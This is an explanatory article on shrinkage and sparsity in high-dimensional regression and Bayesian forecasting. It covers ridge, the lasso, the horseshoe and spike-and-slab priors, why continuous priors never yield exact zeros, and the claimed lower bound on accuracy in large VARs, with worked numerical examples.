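# Shrinkage and sparsity in high-dimensional regression and forecasting

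## Regression with many predictors and two ways to restrain it

Shrinkage and sparsity are two ways of restraining a regression that has many predictors. A regression relates an outcome, such as next quarter's inflation, to other quantities, called predictors, and gives each predictor a number called a coefficient. Shrinkage pulls the estimated coefficients towards zero without requiring any of them to equal zero. Sparsity means that some coefficients are exactly zero, which leaves their predictors out of the model. With either one, the regression fits the existing data a little less closely, in the hope that it will predict new data better.

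The restraint a regression needs depends mostly on its number of predictors per observation, which can be very large. Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague (2026), in *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error*, give the example of predicting blood pressure from 200,000 genetic variants in 100 patients. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) includes a regression for toy-car sales on Amazon with 11,546 predictors and 9,212 cars. Statisticians call such problems high-dimensional. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) explain in *High-Dimensional Statistics* that classical theory assumed few predictors and many observations, and that many methods based on it become unstable when the number of predictors is comparable to the number of observations.

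### The linear model and overfitting

With k predictors, the linear model for observation i is

yᵢ = β₁xᵢ₁ + β₂xᵢ₂ + … + βₖxᵢₖ + εᵢ,

where the β's are the unknown coefficients and εᵢ is an error with mean zero and variance σ². Least squares, the standard method, picks the coefficients that make the sum of squared residuals (the gaps between the actual and the fitted outcomes) as small as possible. If there are more predictors than observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the sample perfectly, and least squares has no way to choose among them.

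Least squares starts to forecast poorly well before that point. Suppose an outcome is pure noise with variance 1, and a forecaster regresses 200 observations of it on 100 unrelated predictors. Least squares will still find coefficients that account for about half of the variation in the sample. This is overfitting, because the coefficients have adapted to the noise and only add error on new data. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) gives the average squared forecast error of least squares as σ²(1 + k/n), where σ² is the noise variance, k is the number of predictors and n is the number of observations. The error in this example is 1.5, compared with 1.0 for a forecaster who ignored all 100 predictors.

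The addition is k/n when the predictors are uncorrelated in the sample. Randomly drawn predictors will show some correlation by chance, which makes the addition larger. *Dense Signals, Linear Estimators, and Out-of-Sample Prediction for High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2011) gives it as k/(n − k − 1). For 200 observations and an error variance of 1, that is 0.11 with 20 predictors, 1.01 with 100 and about 21 with 190.

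### Bias and variance

In a regression with 200 observations, an error variance of 1, and uncorrelated predictors that each have a variance of 1, every least-squares coefficient has a variance of 1/200 = 0.005. Its standard error, the typical size of its sampling error, is therefore 0.071. An estimate of 0.05 is less than one standard error from zero and could easily be noise, while an estimate of 0.30 is more than four standard errors from zero and almost certainly is not noise.

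*The Risk of Machine Learning* (2017) gives the general result that, for uncorrelated predictors on a common scale like these, the expected squared forecast error equals the squared error of the coefficients, up to a constant. A hundred coefficients with a variance of 0.005 each therefore add 0.5 to the expected squared forecast error, the same amount as before.

The squared error of any estimate has two parts:

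expected squared error = variance + bias².

Variance is how much an estimate would move from one sample to another, and bias is how far off it is on average. Least squares has no bias in the linear model, so its error is all variance. Multiplying every estimate by 0.8 lowers the variance from 0.005 to 0.0032 but introduces a bias of 0.2β, where β is the true coefficient. The mean squared error, which is the variance plus the squared bias, is then 0.0033 if β is 0.05 and 0.0068 if β is 0.30, compared with 0.005 for least squares. The break-even point is a β of about 0.21. Uniform shrinkage therefore helps when most coefficients are small, though it increases the error on the large ones.

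In *Ridge Regularization*, Hastie (2020) called the least-squares coefficients from a simulation with 100 observations and 54 predictors "wild but unbiased". Although the predictors could explain 77% of the variation in the outcome, the shrunken coefficients were much closer to the true values and gave better predictions.

### Ridge, lasso and subset selection

Ridge regression, the lasso and subset selection each add a penalty, weighted by a constant c, to the sum of squared residuals. The penalty is the sum of the squared coefficients in ridge regression, the sum of their absolute values in the lasso, and the number of nonzero coefficients in subset selection. When the predictors are uncorrelated, each method acts on one coefficient at a time, and Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, worked out what it does to a least-squares estimate b.

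Ridge multiplies b by a constant, which is n/(n + c) in the example. The lasso moves b towards zero by a fixed distance, c/(2n), and stops if it reaches zero. Subset selection keeps b unchanged when nb² is larger than c and otherwise replaces it with zero. The penalties in the table are illustrative, chosen to give round numbers.

| Rule | Penalty weight c | Effect on an estimate | 0.05 becomes | 0.30 becomes |
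|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0 | none | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Ridge | 50 | multiply by 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Lasso | 40 | move 0.10 towards zero, stop at zero | 0 | 0.20 |
| Subset selection | 2 | keep if larger than 0.10 in size, else drop | 0 | 0.30 |

The lasso sets some coefficients to exactly zero and ridge does not, because their penalties have different slopes close to zero. Ridge penalizes the square of each coefficient, which is negligible when the coefficient is tiny. Shrinking a coefficient from 0.01 to 0 therefore barely reduces the penalty, and any trace of a relationship in the sample is enough to keep the coefficient away from zero. The lasso penalizes the absolute value, which has the same slope however small the coefficient is, so a coefficient stays at zero unless it improves the fit by a definite amount.

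Each rule has a drawback. Ridge never drops a predictor. Subset selection sets an estimate of 0.099 to 0 but leaves an estimate of 0.101 unchanged, so a slight change in the data can produce a quite different model. Tibshirani thought this could make its predictions less accurate. The lasso avoids this jump by reducing 0.101 to 0.001, but it also takes 0.10 off the estimate of 0.30, even though the evidence for that coefficient is strong.

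Tibshirani also compared the rules on medical data, using eight predictors of the level of prostate-specific antigen in men awaiting surgery. The lasso and subset selection kept the same three predictors. The coefficients from subset selection tended to be larger than in the full least-squares model, which is common when predictors are positively correlated, because the remaining coefficients absorb part of the effect of the predictors removed. The lasso made them smaller. The lasso therefore both shrinks coefficients and sets some of them to exactly zero.

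In practice c is unknown, and researchers usually choose it by cross-validation. They repeatedly set aside part of the data, fit the model to the rest with various values of c, and choose the value that gives the best predictions on the held-out data.

Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, distinguish sparse modelling, which selects a small set of predictors with the most predictive power, from dense modelling, which allows for the possibility that all the predictors matter, even if each matters only a little. In a dense model, most or all coefficients are non-zero and many are small. Economists still disagree about whether sparse or dense models suit their data better.

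### Priors, posteriors and predictive densities

Bayesian statistics arrives at similar rules by treating the coefficients as uncertain quantities with a probability distribution. The prior is their distribution before the data come in. Bayes' rule combines it with the likelihood, which is the probability of the data for given coefficients, to form the posterior:

p(β | data) ∝ p(data | β) × p(β).

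Suppose the prior for a coefficient in the example is normal with mean zero and variance 0.02. The posterior is then also normal, with mean 0.8b and variance 0.004. Its mean is the ridge estimate from the table. Hastie notes that, in general, a normal prior with variance v gives the ridge estimate with c = σ²/v as its posterior mean. The posterior also has a spread. For the estimate of 0.05, it has mean 0.04 and standard deviation 0.063, so small negative values remain quite plausible.

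Most models have posteriors too complicated to write down, and statisticians explore them by simulation. A posterior draw is one set of coefficient values sampled from the posterior, and a typical analysis collects thousands. To forecast, the statistician works out the distribution of the future observation for each draw and averages over the draws. The result is the predictive density, the full probability distribution that the model gives for a future observation:

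p(y_new | data) = ∫ p(y_new | β) p(β | data) dβ.

*Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance* (Martin, Frazier and colleagues, 2022) treats this average as the core of the approach because it carries the uncertainty about the coefficients into the forecast. The predictive density is wide partly because of the error ε, which no model can remove, and partly because the draws differ.

### Scoring a forecast

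A point forecast is a single number, usually the mean of the predictive density, while a density forecast is the full predictive density. They require different scores, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

The usual score for point forecasts is the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared forecast error, so lower is better. For density forecasts, economists mostly use the log predictive likelihood, or log score, which is the logarithm of the predictive density at the value that occurred. Higher scores are better, though some statisticians flip the sign. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that the log score is strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the distribution they believe. Economists commonly regard it as the broadest measure of density accuracy,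 according to *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (2025).

Suppose two normal forecasts both have a mean of zero, but one has a variance of 1 and the other a variance of 2. Their root mean squared errors are identical because their point forecasts are the same, but their log scores differ. If the outcome is 0, the narrow forecast scores −0.92 and the wide one −1.27. If the outcome is 3, the narrow forecast scores −5.42 and the wide one −3.52. A forecast that is too wide usually scores slightly worse, while one that is too narrow occasionally scores much worse. This matters for methods that restrain a regression. In *Bayesian Shrinkage in High-Dimensional VAR Models* (2025), for instance, ridge regression often gave competitive point forecasts but understated the uncertainty when there were many parameters.

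### Vector autoregressions

Much of the evidence on shrinkage and sparsity in forecasting comes from the vector autoregression, or VAR, a model that predicts several time series from their own and each other's past values. Central banks use VARs a great deal. In the notation of Hauzenberger, Huber and Onorante (2020), in *Combining Shrinkage and Sparsity in Conjugate Vector Autoregressive Models*, a VAR for m series with p lags is

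yₜ = A₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Aₚyₜ₋ₚ + C + εₜ.

Here yₜ holds the values of all m series at time t, each A is an m-by-m matrix of coefficients, and C holds the intercepts. Each series has its own equation with an intercept and p lags of all m series, so the model has m(mp + 1) coefficients.

The number of coefficients in a vector autoregression (VAR) grows with the square of m, the number of series. With four lags, a model of three series has 39 coefficients and a model of twenty has 1,620. A monthly model with a hundred series and twelve lags has 120,100. Fifty years of quarterly data provide only 200 observations, and each equation in the twenty-series model has 81 coefficients to estimate from them. The lags of economic series are also highly correlated with one another, which makes their separate effects hard to tell apart. Hauzenberger and colleagues attribute the imprecise forecasts of least-squares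 VARs to overfitting.

In a time-varying parameter model, each coefficient can take a new value in every period, which suits an economy whose workings change. Huber, Koop and Onorante (2019), in *Inducing Sparsity and Shrinkage in Time-Varying Parameter Models*, warn that such models can fit the past very well but forecast poorly.

### The main priors

Forecasters who work with large VARs mostly restrain them through the prior. The simplest choice is the Gaussian (normal) prior already used above,

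βⱼ ~ N(0, v).

If v is the same for every coefficient, all the coefficients in the example, including the useful ones, shrink by the same proportion. The long-established Minnesota prior for VARs is also Gaussian. It pulls the system towards a simple benchmark, typically one in which each series follows a random walk, so that the best guess for its next value is its current one.

The Laplace prior has the density

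p(βⱼ) = (1/2s) exp(−|βⱼ|/s),

with a sharp peak at zero and fatter tails than a normal distribution of the same variance. Its posterior mode, the single most probable set of coefficients, is the lasso estimate, as Tibshirani pointed out, and a regression with this prior therefore goes by the name of the Bayesian lasso. In the example a scale s of 0.05 reproduces the shift of 0.10 in the table. The exact zeros belong to the mode only, however, and the rest of the posterior is spread around zero. Banerjee, Castillo and Ghosal (2021), in *Bayesian inference in high-dimensional models*, see a weakness here, because the Laplace prior does not put enough of its probability near zero to draw the whole posterior in.

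Global-local priors are a large family that allows a different amount of shrinkage for each coefficient:

βⱼ ~ N(0, τ²λⱼ²), λⱼ ~ f, τ ~ g.

The global scale τ is common to all coefficients and sets the general level of shrinkage. The local scale λⱼ applies to a single coefficient, and a large value exempts that coefficient from most of the shrinkage. Members of the family differ in the distributions f and g. The Bayesian lasso, for example, uses an exponential distribution for the local variances. *Bayesian Global-Local Regularization* (Datta, Polson and Sokolov, 2025) also multiplies the prior variance by the error variance σ², because a global scale that ignores the noise can make the posterior badly behaved. In the example σ² is 1, so the two versions are the same.

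The best-known global-local prior is the horseshoe, which gives each local scale a half-Cauchy distribution,

λⱼ ~ C⁺(0, 1).

This distribution covers positive values only. It has a good deal of probability near zero and a very long tail. Piironen and Vehtari (2017), in *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors*, explain its effect through the shrinkage factor κⱼ, the proportion by which the estimate shrinks for given scales. In the example it is

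κⱼ = 1/(1 + 200τ²λⱼ²).

If τ is 0.071, 200τ² is about 1, so a local scale of 0.1 removes 99% of the estimate and a local scale of 10 removes 1%. Under the half-Cauchy distribution, κⱼ is most likely to be close to 0 or 1, and its density has the U shape that gave the horseshoe prior its name. Current work also uses the prior in large VARs. *Large Bayesian VARs for Binary, Censored and Count Variables* (2025) puts it on every lag coefficient but not on the intercepts.

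The spike-and-slab prior is a mixture. Giannone and colleagues write it as

βⱼ ~ N(0, σ²γ²) with probability q, and βⱼ = 0 with probability 1 − q.

The spike is a point mass, a positive probability on the single value zero, and the slab is the wide normal distribution. The parameter q controls sparsity, and γ² separately controls how much the included coefficients shrink. When q = 1, every predictor is included and the prior is the Gaussian one again. Some versions replace the point mass with a very narrow normal distribution, called a continuous spike.

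The posterior under this prior gives each predictor an inclusion probability, the probability that its coefficient is not zero. In the example, with q = 0.5 and a slab variance of 0.02, an estimate of 0.30 has an inclusion probability above 99%. An estimate of 0.05 has one of about 35%, so roughly 65 in 100 posterior draws set that coefficient to exactly zero. Among the priors described here, only the spike-and-slab with a point mass gives an exact zero a positive probability.

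## Why a continuous prior never produces an exact zero

Continuous shrinkage priors such as the Gaussian, the Laplace and the horseshoe pull coefficients towards zero, sometimes very strongly, but the posterior probability that a coefficient equals exactly zero is zero whatever the data. This is because a continuous prior gives every single value probability zero, and Bayes' rule cannot give positive posterior probability to an event with zero prior probability.

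### The proof

A prior with a density gives probability to intervals, and the probability of an interval is the area under the density curve above it. For any small distance ε,

P(β = 0) ≤ P(−ε ≤ β ≤ ε) = area under p(β) between −ε and ε.

The area under the prior density between −ε and ε falls to zero as ε does. P(β = 0) is no larger than any of these areas, so it must be zero. The same holds for 0.05 or any other single value.

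Bayes' rule cannot bring the lost probability back. In the lecture notes *Bayesian nonparametric statistics*, Castillo (2024) writes the posterior probability of a set B of coefficient values in a form equivalent to

P(β in B | data) = ∫_B p(data | β) p(β) dβ / ∫ p(data | β) p(β) dβ.

In Bayes' rule, the numerator for the posterior probability of a set B adds up the likelihood over the values in B, each weighted by the prior. If the prior gives B zero probability, the numerator is zero, and so is the posterior probability of B. A continuous prior gives zero probability to the set containing only the value zero, so the posterior does too. A larger sample doesn't change this, because the likelihood at zero is finite and is multiplied by a prior probability of zero.

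In the running example, 200 observations give an estimate of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.071. If the prior is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05, the data contribute a precision (one over the variance) of 200 and the prior contributes 400. The posterior therefore has a variance of 1/600, a standard deviation of 0.041 and a mean of 0.05 × 200/600 = 0.017. Its density at zero is 9.0, up from 8.0 in the prior, so the data make values near zero slightly more probable. But the posterior probability of lying within 0.01 of zero is 18%, within 0.001 it is 1.8%, and within 0.0001 it is 0.18%. The probability approaches zero as the interval narrows.

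With many coefficients, say 100, the probability that at least one is exactly zero is still zero, because it is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, each of which is zero.

### The horseshoe's infinite density at zero

The horseshoe looks like a possible exception, because its density is infinite at zero. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Horseshoe Priors and MDP*, restate a theorem of Carvalho, Polson and Scott (2010), in *The horseshoe estimator for sparse signals*, which gives bounds on that density. With the global scale τ set to 1,

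(K/2) log(1 + 4/β²) < p(β) < K log(1 + 2/β²), where K = 1/√(2π³) ≈ 0.127.

Both bounds go to infinity as β approaches zero, but very slowly. The density is still below 2 at β = 0.001 and below 4 at one millionth. Integrating the upper bound gives

P(−ε ≤ β ≤ ε) < 2Kε [log(1 + 2/ε²) + 2].

The factor ε shrinks much faster than the logarithm grows, so the right-hand side goes to zero. The prior therefore assigns zero probability to the point zero, even though its density is infinite there.

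The same result follows more directly from the construction of the prior. Once the scales are fixed, a global-local prior is a normal distribution, which gives zero no probability unless one of the scales is zero. The half-Cauchy distribution of the local scale is also continuous, so a scale of exactly zero has probability zero. The coefficient therefore still has no probability of being exactly zero after averaging over the scales. Zhai and Ročková (2026) show in *Horseshoe Predictive Inference* that the posterior density of the local scale always has a peak at zero, and that most of the posterior gathers around that peak when the estimate is small. The prior can therefore shrink a coefficient almost to zero, but never all the way.

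Unlike a continuous prior, a prior with a point mass at zero can produce a coefficient of exactly zero. Piironen and Vehtari write the spike-and-slab prior in the same form as the horseshoe, except that the local scale can take only the values 0 and 1. The scale is therefore 0 with positive probability, and when it is, the coefficient is also 0.

### A continuous spike

Stochastic search variable selection is a popular method that uses a spike-and-slab prior with a continuous spike. This prior is a mixture of two normal distributions, so it has a density and the proof applies unchanged, even though the method's name and output suggest that it removes predictors. *Bayesian Inference with the l1-ball Prior* (2020) describes replacing the point mass with a continuous spike as a trade-off that made computation easier but eliminated the prior's positive probability at zero.

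Suppose the spike has a standard deviation of 0.01 and a prior weight of 90%, and the slab has a standard deviation of 0.5. For the estimate of 0.05, about 98% of the posterior draws then come from the spike. The coefficient in those draws is normal with mean 0.001 and standard deviation 0.01, so it is nearly always small but never exactly zero. The 98% is the probability that the coefficient belongs to the spike, which is useful but differs from the probability that it is zero.

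The table gives the probability that a coefficient is close to zero under each of four priors. The horseshoe has τ = 0.071, as before, and the point-mass prior has the same slab and weights as the continuous-spike prior.

| Prior | Within 0.01 of zero | Within 0.001 | Within 0.0001 | Exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.05 | 16% | 1.6% | 0.16% | 0 |
| Horseshoe | 22% | 3.8% | 0.55% | 0 |
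| Continuous spike and slab | 62% | 7.2% | 0.72% | 0 |
| Point mass and slab | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In *Singularities in Bayesian Inference*, De Iorio, Heinecke and colleagues (2025) find that continuous priors with infinite density at zero often shrink coefficients similarly to those with finite density, when their tails and other features are alike. An infinite density at zero is therefore a poor guide to how a prior behaves, and it cannot replace a point mass.

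### The posterior probability of zero under a point mass

With a point mass, the posterior probability of zero comes from comparing two explanations of the estimate b. If the coefficient is zero, b is normal with mean zero and variance s², which is 0.005 in the example. If the coefficient comes from a slab with variance γ², then b varies both because the coefficient does and because of sampling error, and its variance is s² + γ². Write N(b; v) for the height at b of a normal density with mean zero and variance v, and q for the prior inclusion probability. Bayes' rule gives

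P(β = 0 | b) = (1 − q) N(b; s²) / [(1 − q) N(b; s²) + q N(b; s² + γ²)].

With q = 0.1, a slab standard deviation of 0.5 and the estimate of 0.05, the two heights are 4.39 and 0.79. The numerator is 0.9 × 4.39 = 3.95 and the other term in the denominator is 0.1 × 0.79 = 0.08, so the posterior probability of zero is 3.95/4.03, or 98%.

The prior odds on zero were 9 to 1, and the data multiplied them by 5.6 because a slab this wide mostly predicts estimates of several tenths, so 0.05 would be unusually small. Widening the slab therefore makes zero more probable even if the data stay the same. Piironen and Vehtari list this sensitivity to the slab width and the prior inclusion probability among the drawbacks of spike-and-slab priors. The next table shows the posterior probability of an exact zero under three choices.

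| Prior inclusion probability | Slab standard deviation | Estimate 0.05 | Estimate 0.20 | Estimate 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 65% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 98% | 56% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 99.8% | 92% | 7% |

The three priors give fairly similar results for 0.05 and 0.30, but not for 0.20. That estimate is 2.8 standard errors from zero, so a conventional significance test would reject zero, but the middle prior still leaves more than half of the posterior probability at zero. A point mass makes exact zeros possible, but their number depends a good deal on values the researcher has to choose.

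### Substitutes for an inclusion probability

Under a continuous prior, every coefficient has an inclusion probability of 1, so this probability does not distinguish the predictors that matter from those that don't. Researchers need another quantity to select predictors.

One candidate to replace the inclusion probability under a continuous prior is 1 − κ, where κ is the shrinkage factor. *Continuous-Time Bayesian Networks with Structured Shrinkage Priors for Modelling Multimorbidity Trajectories* (2026), which models how patients accumulate diseases, compared a spike-and-slab prior with three continuous ones: a structured normal prior, the Bayesian lasso and a version of the horseshoe. It applied a cutoff of 0.5 to the inclusion probability under the spike-and-slab prior and to the posterior mean of 1 − κ under the others. Under the continuous priors, essentially every coefficient exceeded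 the cutoff, including the irrelevant ones. Only the spike-and-slab prior separated the relevant coefficients from the irrelevant ones.

The cutoff may explain part of this failure. A Gaussian prior with one fixed variance gives every coefficient the same 1 − κ, which is one third when the prior standard deviation is 0.05, so any cutoff keeps all the predictors or none. The horseshoe in the running example gives 0.36 for the estimate of 0.05 and 0.88 for the estimate of 0.30, so a cutoff of 0.5 would work there, dropping the first and keeping the second. The study found that the continuous priors still ranked the coefficients informatively, though only modestly well.

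Banerjee, Castillo and Villers (2026), in *Multiple testing with the horseshoe*, propose a substitute with better theoretical support. Their s-value is twice the smaller of the posterior probabilities that the coefficient is negative and that it is positive. Under the Gaussian prior with standard deviation 0.05, the estimate of 0.05 leaves a 34% probability of a negative coefficient, so the s-value is 0.68. The researcher declares a coefficient non-zero if its s-value is below a chosen level, such as 0.05. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, for independent noisy measurements whose true means are mostly zero, the rule's worst-case sum of the false discovery rate and the miss rate approaches the lowest possible value as the number of measurements grows. However, the rule classifies the coefficients after estimation and does not change the posterior draws.

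### Draws, modes and means

A posterior is a distribution, so "the estimate is zero" can refer to its mode, its mean or a single draw. Any one of these can be zero when the others are not.

Confusion on this point usually comes from the lasso, whose estimate is the posterior mode under a Laplace prior and can be exactly zero. In the example, a Laplace prior with scale 0.05 and an estimate of 0.05 put the mode at zero, but the posterior mean is 0.019, with a standard deviation of 0.044. About 66% of the draws are positive, 34% are negative and none is zero. Castillo notes that a draw of the whole coefficient vector from this posterior almost surely contains no zeros. *Sparsity by Default* (2026), on variable selection in Gaussian process regression, likewise warns that the mode is sparse but the mean is not.

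With a point mass at zero, the posterior mean is misleading. Polson and Scott (2010), in *Local Shrinkage Rules, Lévy Processes, and Regularized Regression*, point out that coefficients averaged over all possible sets of predictors are non-zero with probability 1, even when the true coefficients are zero. With q = 0.1 and a slab standard deviation of 0.5, 98 in 100 posterior draws for the coefficient whose least-squares estimate is 0.05 are exactly zero. The other two average 0.049, so the overall mean is about 0.001. The mean would be exactly zero only if the least-squares estimate were exactly zero, and sampling noise rules that out. Castillo notes that the posterior median, by contrast, is exactly zero for all estimates below a threshold, which is about 0.21 in this example.

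| Prior, for an estimate of 0.05 | Mode | Mean | Draws exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.017 | none |
| Laplace, scale 0.05 | 0 | 0.019 | none |
| Horseshoe, τ = 0.071 | 0 | 0.018 | none |
| Point mass, q = 0.1, slab 0.5 | 0 | 0.001 | 98% |

The zero in the horseshoe's row is uninformative because the posterior mode is zero for any data set. The prior density is infinite at zero and the likelihood there is positive, so the posterior density is also infinite there. For the estimate of 0.30, the mode is still zero, although the posterior mean is 0.26.

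A predictive density averages over posterior draws. A forecast from the lasso estimate uses only the predictors with non-zero coefficients, but every draw from the Bayesian lasso posterior includes every predictor. Under a prior with a point mass at zero, each draw can leave out most predictors, even though the average forecast gives all of them a little weight.

Most of the literature uses "shrinkage" for any pull towards zero. *Robustifying Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2025) uses "genuine shrinkage" only for priors that can set a parameter to exactly zero, and so does not call the Laplace prior a shrinkage prior.

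### Whether exact zeros are realistic

This matters little if true coefficients are never exactly zero. Polson and Scott report that many Bayesians would rather shrink than select because they find exact zeros unrealistic. On that view, a continuous prior loses nothing by ruling out exact zeros, and a prior with a point mass at zero puts most of its probability on a false hypothesis.

The statistician Andrew Gelman defended a similar view of the social sciences in a blog reply to Tibshirani. Tibshirani had argued for a "bet on sparsity" because methods like the lasso can estimate the coefficients efficiently if few of them matter, while no method can recover the model without a lot of data per coefficient if many do. Gelman answered that in a dense world there is no separate set of true predictors to recover, so failing to recover it is no loss. One of his examples was a survey that asks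 people how many members of various groups they know. Older people know more older people, and the size of that difference varies between men and women and from place to place. He expected that, with enough data, none of these differences would turn out to be exactly equal. He granted that sparse estimates can be faster to compute, easier to understand and more stable.

There is also evidence that a prior without exact zeros can do well when some coefficients really are zero. Polson and Scott simulated 100 data sets with a yes-or-no outcome, 500 observations and 25 predictors, 20 of which had coefficients of exactly zero. The median sum of squared errors in the coefficients was 0.7 for the horseshoe, 19.0 for maximum likelihood, and 12.3 for the lasso, which can produce exact zeros, with a penalty chosen by cross-validation. They did not include a point-mass prior because the computation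 would have been difficult. The five non-zero coefficients were also large, which is when the lasso's fixed reduction can do the most harm. Carvalho and colleagues did compare the horseshoe with a point-mass prior and found that its estimates were close to those from averaging over models. Both results concern point estimates and provide little information about the spread of the draws, since the posterior mean is non-zero under either kind of prior.

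The main reply to the objection is that a zero can stand for an effect too small to estimate. A commenter on Gelman's post argued that many relationships are so close to zero that researchers can treat them as zero in practice. In the running example, it would take about 40,000 observations for a true coefficient of 0.01 to be two standard errors from zero, and leaving out its predictor adds only 0.0001 to an error variance of 1. Two hundred observations are also too few to distinguish such effects from zero. The density at the estimate of 0.05 is 4.39 if the coefficient is exactly zero and 4.37 if it comes from the continuous spike with standard deviation 0.01. De Iorio and colleagues call a set of coefficients "compressible" if their sizes fall so quickly that a sparse set approximates it well. For such a set, a point mass is a reasonable approximation even if no coefficient is zero.

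The commenter also observed that every regression contains exact zeros, since a variable the researcher never collected has a coefficient of zero by default. Gelman accepted that his own models were sparse in this sense, because they included only a few predictors.

The reply is weaker when there is no gap between large and small effects, which is how Gelman described the problems he worked on. Leaving out 100 uncorrelated predictors with unit variance adds 0.01 to the error variance if their coefficients are 0.01, but 0.25 if they are 0.05. In the second case, a prior that treats the coefficients as zero discards useful information.

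Hauzenberger and colleagues ask why, in a vector autoregression (VAR), a coefficient very close to zero would not serve as well as an exact zero. They consider the difference negligible in small systems but expect it to matter with 1,000 or 10,000 coefficients, because each one that is merely close to zero keeps some uncertainty of its own.

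## The lower bound on accuracy for one coefficient near zero

Under a continuous prior, a coefficient whose true value is zero keeps some posterior uncertainty, however strong the shrinkage. Two papers by overlapping groups of economists call this a lower bound on accuracy and use it to argue for adding exact zeros to a model that already shrinks its coefficients. For a single coefficient, a short calculation gives the size of this uncertainty, which depends on the prior and the sample and can be much larger than the actual error of the estimate.

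### The claim and its wording

Huber and colleagues write that shrinkage faces a "lower bound on the degree of certainty", because the scales in the prior may come close to zero but never equal it. In their conclusion, they call this a "lower bound on accuracy". Hauzenberger and colleagues use the second phrase and add that the bound holds "under the specific prior distribution". The wording is a little confusing, since the lower limit is on uncertainty, which puts an upper limit on accuracy. Huber and colleagues explained the point more plainly in an earlier version, a working paper from November 2019, where they said that estimates near zero are not precisely zero and some estimation uncertainty remains.

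The argument has three premises:

1. A continuous shrinkage prior gives every coefficient a positive scale.
2. With a positive scale and a finite sample, the posterior variance of the coefficient is positive.
3. If the true coefficient is zero, this variance makes forecasts less accurate than they would be without the predictor.

The conclusion is that a continuous prior limits how accurate a model can be about an irrelevant predictor.

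Under a continuous prior, the posterior variance must be positive, because a variance of zero would require all the posterior probability to sit on a single value. Huber and colleagues assert that this variance harms forecasts but offer no theorem for it, and Hauzenberger and colleagues cite them for the bound instead of proving it.

Huber and colleagues give an illustration from a simulated regression with 400 observations and 30 predictors whose coefficients could drift over time. For one coefficient that was zero throughout, the posterior mean under the horseshoe was very close to zero, but the interval between the posterior's 5th and 95th percentiles was still appreciably wide. Setting small values to zero in each posterior draw collapsed the interval to zero. The example covers only one coefficient in one simulated data set, and they say only that the uncertainty "could spill over" into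 poor forecasts.

### The posterior variance under a Gaussian prior

In the running example, the least-squares estimate b is normal with mean β and variance σ²/n, where n is 200 and σ² is 1. Suppose the prior for β is normal with mean zero and standard deviation τ. By Bayes' rule,

p(β | b) ∝ exp[−n(b − β)²/(2σ²)] × exp[−β²/(2τ²)].

Collecting the terms in β² and β gives another normal distribution, with

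variance V = 1/(n/σ² + 1/τ²) and mean (1 − κ)b, where κ = 1/(1 + nτ²/σ²).

Here κ is the shrinkage factor that Piironen and Vehtari derive for uncorrelated predictors, with the local scale set to 1.

With τ at 0.05, V is again 1/600, or 0.00167. The formula for V does not include the estimate b, so the variance is 0.00167 even if b is exactly zero. In general, V is smaller than both the prior variance τ² and the sampling variance σ²/n, but never less than half of the smaller one.

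Hauzenberger and colleagues use the matrix version of this formula. In their vector autoregression, the posterior variances of the coefficients in an equation are proportional to the diagonal of

[X′X + V₀⁻¹]⁻¹,

where X holds the predictors and V₀ is the prior variance matrix. They say that an entry of this matrix is zero only if the model excludes the predictor. This is true of the diagonal entries. The entries off the diagonal, which are covariances, can be zero when both predictors are in the model, as they are for the uncorrelated predictors of the running example.

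### Posterior variance and actual error

The posterior variance describes the spread of the posterior around its own mean. The actual error is the distance between that mean and the true coefficient. If the true coefficient is zero, b varies around zero with variance σ²/n, and the posterior mean is (1 − κ)b, so

expected squared error = (1 − κ)²σ²/n.

With τ at 0.05, κ is two thirds and the expected squared error, (1 − κ)²σ²/n, is 0.005/9, or about 0.00056. The posterior variance is (1 − κ)σ²/n, which overstates this error threefold.

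A non-zero coefficient adds squared bias, and for one coefficient the ridge regression formula in *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) becomes

expected squared error = (1 − κ)²σ²/n + κ²β².

The expected squared error equals the posterior variance V when β is τ in size. A Gaussian posterior therefore overstates the error for coefficients smaller in size than the prior standard deviation and understates it for larger ones. For a true coefficient of 0.30, the expected squared error is 0.041, about 24 times V. Averaged over coefficients drawn from the prior, the expected squared error equals V, so the calculation is correct. The posterior overstates the error for a zero coefficient because zero is only one of many possible values under the prior.

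The horseshoe can also understate its error. *The Horseshoe Estimator* (van der Pas, Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2014) shows this for independent noisy measurements, a setting equivalent to regression with uncorrelated predictors. If the common scale is very small and the non-zero coefficients are not quite large enough to avoid the shrinkage, the total posterior variance can be far below the actual squared error.

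### What one coefficient does to a forecast

If the predictor's next value is 1 and its true coefficient is zero, including it raises a point forecast's expected squared error from 1 to 1.00056. The density forecast also includes the spread of the posterior draws, which makes it slightly too wide: its variance is 1.00167, while the variance of the forecast errors is 1.00056.

The expected log score is only 0.00028 lower than that of a forecaster who knows that the coefficient is zero. Nearly all of this loss comes from the error in the posterior mean, and about a thousandth comes from the excess width. This agrees with the view of Hauzenberger and colleagues that the bound is negligible in small systems. But the loss from excess width grows roughly with the square of the excess, so it can become important when many coefficients each contribute a little.

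Huber and colleagues also say that the bound can lead to overfitting. Overfitting is an error in the posterior mean, which is small but not zero, so it corresponds to the 0.00056 in the example. The 0.00167 is a separate problem that affects only the density forecast. A model that correctly left the predictor out would avoid both.

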